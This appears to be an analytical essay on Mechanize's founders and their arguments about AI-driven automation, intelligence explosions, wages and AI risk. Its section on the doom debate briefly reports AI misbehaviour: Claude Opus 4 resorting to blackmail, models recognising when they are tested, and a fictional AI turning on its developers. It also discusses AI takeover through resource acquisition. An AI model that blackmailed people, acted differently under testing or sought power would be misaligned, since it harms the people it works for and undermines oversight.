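People who expect AI to transform the economy soon often have in mind a shorter route, a software-only intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI improves AI software in a runaway loop while the stock of chips stays about the same. Besiroglu thought this idea focused too narrowly on intelligence, and compared it to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance.

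Erdil also used the light bulb to argue that a brilliant AI in a data center would face delays until the industries around it caught up. The basic idea of heating something until it glows was simple, but Edison had to test many filaments to find one that lasted, and then build power plants and lines because American homes had no electricity.

Patel put the opposing case that AI does not have to master every job before it can improve itself, because AI research is mostly software. Better software also makes AI cheaper to run. Besiroglu estimated that matching GPT-4's abilities had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper by the time of GPT-4o. With better software, the same chips can run many more AI researchers, who can also run more experiments because each one needs less computing power.

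Besiroglu accepted the logic but doubted the estimates. Past discoveries make researchers more productive, but the discoveries that remain are harder to make. Estimates of which effect is stronger in software did not show whether more research effort would make progress accelerate or continue at a steady exponential rate. They were also based on the assumption that research needs only thought. Besiroglu believed that experiments mattered too, because AI software started improving faster just when labs began using much more computing power. Many of the big ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), were also ways to make better use of chips.

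Patel replied that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power. Erdil saw no contradiction, because a lab with plenty of chips can still waste them. If research needs both good ideas and experiments, a shortage of either can slow it.

Patel's best evidence was a survey by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how much progress they would make with one thirtieth of their computing power. They said about a third as much as usual. Kokotajlo chose one thirtieth because he supposed that AIs doing research would work 30 times faster, so each hour of their work would have one thirtieth of the chips. Thirty times the work at a third of the normal productivity would still mean ten times the progress.

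Erdil doubted that individual researchers could know this. Someone short of chips today can still copy what better-equipped colleagues discover, but if the whole industry were short of them, there would be much less to copy. A software-only explosion would also have to improve efficiency by many orders of magnitude on the same hardware, far beyond anything the researchers had experienced. These are good reasons not to treat tenfold as a forecast, but they do not show that the true figure is small. Besiroglu said the data were poor and wanted labs to publish how their research teams performed with different amounts of computing power.

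When Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027, Besiroglu conceded that the likelihood was "quite high". Computing power could not have grown much by then, so software would have to account for most of the progress. His skepticism therefore depends partly on his long timeline for AGI.

### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

AI agents now do a good deal of research work at the leading labs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. These uneven results support Erdil's 2025 warning that research requires more skills than people think, but the doubling in seven months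 fits less well with his expectation of slow progress.

These are success rates on single tasks, so they don't measure how much faster research moves as a whole. Even the thinking part of AI research also takes a lot of computing power. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days.

A second set of figures concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models, which OpenAI had tested on its own unpublished code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

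This could be the start of a feedback loop, but there is a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then have applied those ideas and a backlog of computing power in quick succession. If so, people did much of the research, and much of the remaining progress came from more computing power, as Besiroglu would expect.

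Broader measures of ability also show no matching jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work through a problem. Pretraining loss would not measure this. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that loss measures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

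Anthropic's progress sped up about twofold in late 2025, and some people credit its coding agents. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models had a similar speed-up in 2024, when agents were too weak to explain it. Both speed-ups might have come from each lab adopting large-scale reasoning training, at different times. If AI were already driving a runaway loop, we would expect each lab to keep speeding up, but each seems to have sped up only once.

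Some evidence supports Patel's side too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks greater efficiency, rather than more computing power, accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. But efficiency comes from better data as well as from better ideas about how to build models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. This does not rule out a software loop, because AI can help select data. The tests also used far less computing power than the leading models do.

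The labs keep adding chips as they improve their software, so none of this tests software progress on a fixed stock of chips. The founders' claim that research needs both better software and more chips looks sound, but it is still unclear how far AI researchers could get if the supply of new chips stopped.

### The economy so far

The world economy still grows by roughly 3% a year, about a tenth of the rate that would count as explosive. Current growth can't refute the forecast, because the forecast is about an economy in which AI does nearly all the work.

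Growth at today's rate neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. Mechanize's founders would expect it while people still do most jobs, and economists who expect AI to have only a modest effect would also predict it.

Growth has stayed ordinary, which suggests that AI has fully taken over only a few percent of the economy's work at most. In the review's model, with the middling estimate used earlier, automating 10% of tasks at almost no cost would raise output by about 23%. Even spread over five years, that would add about four percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to miss. Automating 1% would raise output by only about 2%. Companies need time to reorganize, however, so productivity may lag well behind what AI can do.

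## Why was the company's mission disputed?

Mechanize attracted criticism from the day it launched. Some critics thought the company would make AI more dangerous, and felt let down because its founders came from an organization that AI safety researchers valued. Others rejected the founders' claim that full automation was inevitable, or doubted that ordinary people would share in the resulting wealth. These objections are largely independent, since someone who thinks AI is safe can still worry about who will own it.

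### Safety and trust

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, called Besiroglu "a traitor" in reply to his announcement (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*). Another user saw the launch as nearly confirming that Epoch AI's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI.

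Mowshowitz (2025) collected more reactions in *You Better Mechanize*. The physicist Anthony Aguirre respected the founders' earlier work but saw the company as another entrant in the race to AGI. A test that warns the public about a new AI ability also gives labs a target to aim for. The AI researcher Richard Ngo found it jarring that people who had built tests of AI as a public good were now using that work to speed AI up.

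Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had not been part of the AI safety community. Tao Lin, who had talked to all three over several years, agreed. He wrote that they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI development. Ngo still thought they had benefited enough from the community for his criticism to hold.

Chris Leong, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that forecasting groups need staff with varied opinions to counter bias and need outsiders to be able to share information with them freely. Leong said both become harder if staff leave to profit from speeding up AI, whatever Mechanize's founders had believed. One reader replied that a group cannot welcome different views and also control what its former employees do. Another pointed out that people can expect slow progress and still consider AI dangerous, so a group could hire people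 with varied views without hiring those who want to accelerate AI.

Leong also expected the affair to make it harder for Epoch AI to raise money. That has not happened with its largest donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $22.7 million in October 2026, the largest grant listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page.

Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, answered the wider criticism in *What is Epoch?* (June 2025). He wrote that the organization existed to improve public understanding of AI and was neutral on whether faster progress would be good. It was "not a company incubator", and its staff had left for projects with opposing aims. Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch AI co-founder, had gone on to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. Sevilla added that Epoch AI might negotiate a fair price with staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.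 This is a reasonable defense of an organization that never promised to slow AI down, but it does little to reassure people who shared information assuming that nobody would use it to build a company.

Some critics went further and claimed that safety donors had paid for Mechanize. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI, not Mechanize, about $13 million between June 2022 and March 2025, and another $8.5 million in April 2025, when Mechanize launched. In one forum exchange, a commenter wrote that the founders had basically used Open Philanthropy's money to develop a startup idea. Another called the statement misleading and asked for a source. The first commenter then agreed that Open Philanthropy had not knowingly funded Mechanize, but still thought the founders' salaries had likely supported early work on the company. Neither commenter produced evidence of such work.

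Barnett defended speeding up AI in a reply to Leong. He thought a software-only intelligence explosion was unlikely, so automating software engineering would bring roughly the gains one would expect from its share of white-collar wages. Even if he was wrong about that, he thought speeding up AI was probably good, because people alive today would get better medicine and more wealth sooner, and he foresaw no lasting harm that would outweigh these benefits. Leong asked whether he was sure enough to "bet the house on it", and why anyone would want to speed up a field that was already moving so fast. Leong could see a case for acceleration if progress stalled, but thought the founders could have waited until that happened.

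Mowshowitz thought the founders' decision made sense given their beliefs, which he considered badly wrong. Automating ordinary work is mostly a way to get useful services sooner if superintelligence is far away, but it leaves less time to prepare if superintelligence is close. He also objected to how calmly Erdil and Besiroglu talked about losing control. On Patel's podcast, they had compared an AI takeover to a US invasion of Guatemala, from which the US would gain little. They expected AIs to acquire a growing share of the world's resources through trade, without needing force. Mowshowitz asked why AIs with that much power would leave people the rest.

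### The argument about doom

The founders answered the safety critics at length on 25 November 2025. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods will give AI goals alien to ours, and that once AI is more powerful than people, it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals.

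The book compares training to evolution, and nobody could have predicted that evolution would produce a taste for ice cream. The founders replied that evolution can act only on the genome, which contains nothing a person learns during life, while gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They thought this made training more like upbringing, in which a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

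Yudkowsky and Soares also think developers get only one try, because methods that work on weak AI may fail on AI strong enough to defeat humanity. Barnett and colleagues expected a long stage in between, when AI would be like Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which cannot conquer the world. They thought developers could find and fix problems during that stage, much as OpenAI made its models more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

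Their title refers to a different complaint, that the book makes no predictions anyone can test on existing AI. The book's online appendix lists cases of bad behavior, such as Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The founders considered these failings rare, and human rather than alien. They compared distrust of a friendly AI to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned.

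A LessWrong user who signs as S.K. answered the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. argued that GPT-4o's obsession with spirals was hard to call human, and that Grok's outburst had followed an ordinary instruction from an xAI employee, so no hostile user was needed to provoke it. S.K. also found little comfort in human drives, given how many Germans came to support the Nazis.

S.K.'s strongest point is that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world. We would therefore not expect to catch one trying, whatever its goals. The cookie comparison fails for the same reason, since a coworker could poison the office today and chooses not to, while no AI has yet had a real chance to seize power and passed it up.

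S.K. is less convincing on gradual improvement. The main example comes from AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which a company improves its AI step by step and notices only late that the AI has turned against it. The story shows that gradual progress could end badly, but it is not evidence that it would. The founders' argument depends on AI's faults showing up before it learns to hide them, and S.K. notes that leading models can probably already tell when someone is testing them. The argument is also strongest if the founders' own long timelines are right, because faster progress would leave less time to fix faults.

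### Is full automation inevitable?

In *The future of AI is already written* (6 October 2025), Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argued that people will build AI that replaces workers, no matter what any one company does. They compared humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if barriers delay it.

The founders' argument starts from the history of invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Spanish and the Aztecs had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and cities built on grids. They concluded that inventions appear in roughly the same order everywhere, each soon after the earlier ones it depends on.

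Societies have rejected some technologies, but Barnett and colleagues thought that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They argued that the United States could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job, while many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no such substitute. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, so they saw one generation of prohibition as little evidence that such bans last.

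The founders put full automation in that category. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expected tools that assist workers to lose out to full automation in the long run, because such tools will always be limited by the number of workers.

Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, replied three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025), comparing the founders' view to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He wrote that the founders' own example counts against them, because the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but the Aztecs could have used wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas.

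Drago's best example is renewable energy. For a long time it could not compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it until it could. AI began in a similar way. Google published the design of the transformer when keeping it secret would have been more profitable, and OpenAI started as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation.

He also thought the founders had made their claim impossible to refute, because whenever a society goes without a technology, they can say it offered no decisive advantage. A month later, the founders made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares.

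These examples are good evidence that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. Simultaneous inventions do not contradict this, because they show only that a technology rarely depends on one inventor. But renewable energy succeeded because it became a cheap substitute. To prevent full automation in the same way, AI that works with people would have to stay competitive with AI that needs nobody. Drago proposes personal AIs loyal to their users (his company is building them), powerful tools for narrow fields, and cheap models that small groups can run themselves. He admits he cannot guarantee this will work. His criticism weakens the founders' claim that the path is fixed more than it weakens their claim about the long run.

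Someone can believe automation is inevitable and still try to make it arrive sooner. Barnett and colleagues ended by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", and Drago thought that anyone who truly believed in inevitability would have no need to act. However, the founders think only the outcome is fixed. They accept that people can delay it, so people can presumably hasten it too.

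But then the founders cannot use inevitability to defend their choice to hurry. The essay *Water Above the Ocean* makes this argument, although its author also thinks technology largely determines what societies are like. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia gained independence slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died. Faster automation gives societies less time to prepare, so the founders need to show that the benefits of automating sooner outweigh this disadvantage. Their own essay spends only a couple of paragraphs on the question, mostly about medical cures and abundance.

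Their evidence also suggests that Mechanize can make little difference. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained it. If inventions generally follow that soon after they become possible, one company can bring full automation forward only slightly, and so could do little good or harm.

### What happens to wages and wealth

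In April 2025, Besiroglu told TechCrunch that automation would raise wages, because people would be more valuable in jobs AI could not do. By 21 October, *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) had predicted that full automation would make wages collapse, possibly below the minimum a person needs to stay alive. Both forecasts can be right if they refer to different periods. Erdil had said on Patel's podcast that wages should rise at first and eventually fall.

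Earlier in 2025, in an article that Drago quotes, Barnett had estimated a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. He reasoned that AI would greatly increase the supply of labor, while other things that production requires, such as land and energy, could not keep up.

Using Erdil's elasticities of 0.6 for labor and 0.3 for capital, if AI multiplied the supply of labor by 1,000 and nothing else changed, output would rise about 63-fold, but the wage would fall to about 6% of its old level. If capital also grew 1,000-fold, the wage would only halve, and technology that doubled productivity would restore it. Barnett accepted that technological progress might hold wages up for a while, but he expected that progress to slow down eventually.

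A published reply to Barnett questioned why he counted AI as labor rather than capital, since it is a machine that people invest in. With the same elasticities, a thousandfold increase in capital alone would raise wages about eightfold. Wages rose over the industrial era even though power looms replaced weavers. The reply also predicted that people would move up to managing AI workers and that patients would want human doctors for a long time.

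This is a plausible account of the years before full automation. But new machines raised wages because people still had to operate them or do other work that machines could not. Once AI can do every job, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than an AI would cost, even if the AI is classed as capital.

The reply also criticized Barnett for waiting until the end of his article to say that people might live comfortably on other income. Barnett and colleagues made that point the center of *Life after work*. People already receive income from investments, rent and government payments, and the founders expected these to grow enormously. They compared the end of work to the end of child labor, which families stopped needing as they grew richer. They also noted that developed countries' social spending has risen over a century from under 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%.

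The founders' main comparison is with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive most of the welfare benefits. Citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. The founders wrote that after full automation, AI would take the migrants' place and all of humanity would live like Qatari citizens.

Mechanize called a tenfold rise in GDP a very conservative estimate. If US tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. Paying about 270 million adults that much would cost roughly $40 trillion a year, more than the country's entire output today. An economy ten times larger could afford this, but the US government raises most of its revenue from taxes that fall mainly on wages. Under full automation, it would have to tax the owners of AI far more heavily than it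 taxes owners of capital now.

The founders admitted that people with almost no assets might "live dreary lives, and perhaps even starve". They thought this risk was quite small, at least for citizens of rich democracies, because those countries already redistribute a great deal of income. They argued that the rich would have stopped this redistribution long ago if they could.

Drago objected that this history comes from states that needed their people to work. A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens, and many do. He considers Qatar an exception, and thinks such exceptions usually arise because citizens can credibly threaten the government. Automated police and soldiers would remove that threat. Barnett himself had warned in his earlier article that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Mowshowitz also doubts that people could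 keep their property for long in an economy that AIs control.

Starvation seems avoidable, since feeding everyone would take only a tiny share of such a rich economy's output. The loss of political power is harder to dismiss, because people who can no longer strike, and whose taxes no longer matter, would depend on voting rights and property laws that others might have little reason to respect.

The founders' reassurance is weakest for poorer countries. About five in six people live outside high-income countries, many of them with few assets and little welfare to fall back on. Their governments could not easily tax data centers and robot factories in the United States or China, and the founders do not explain why rich countries would share the proceeds. Qatar offers little encouragement as a precedent, because its migrant workers earn wages they can send home, and machines would do those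 jobs in the future the founders describe.
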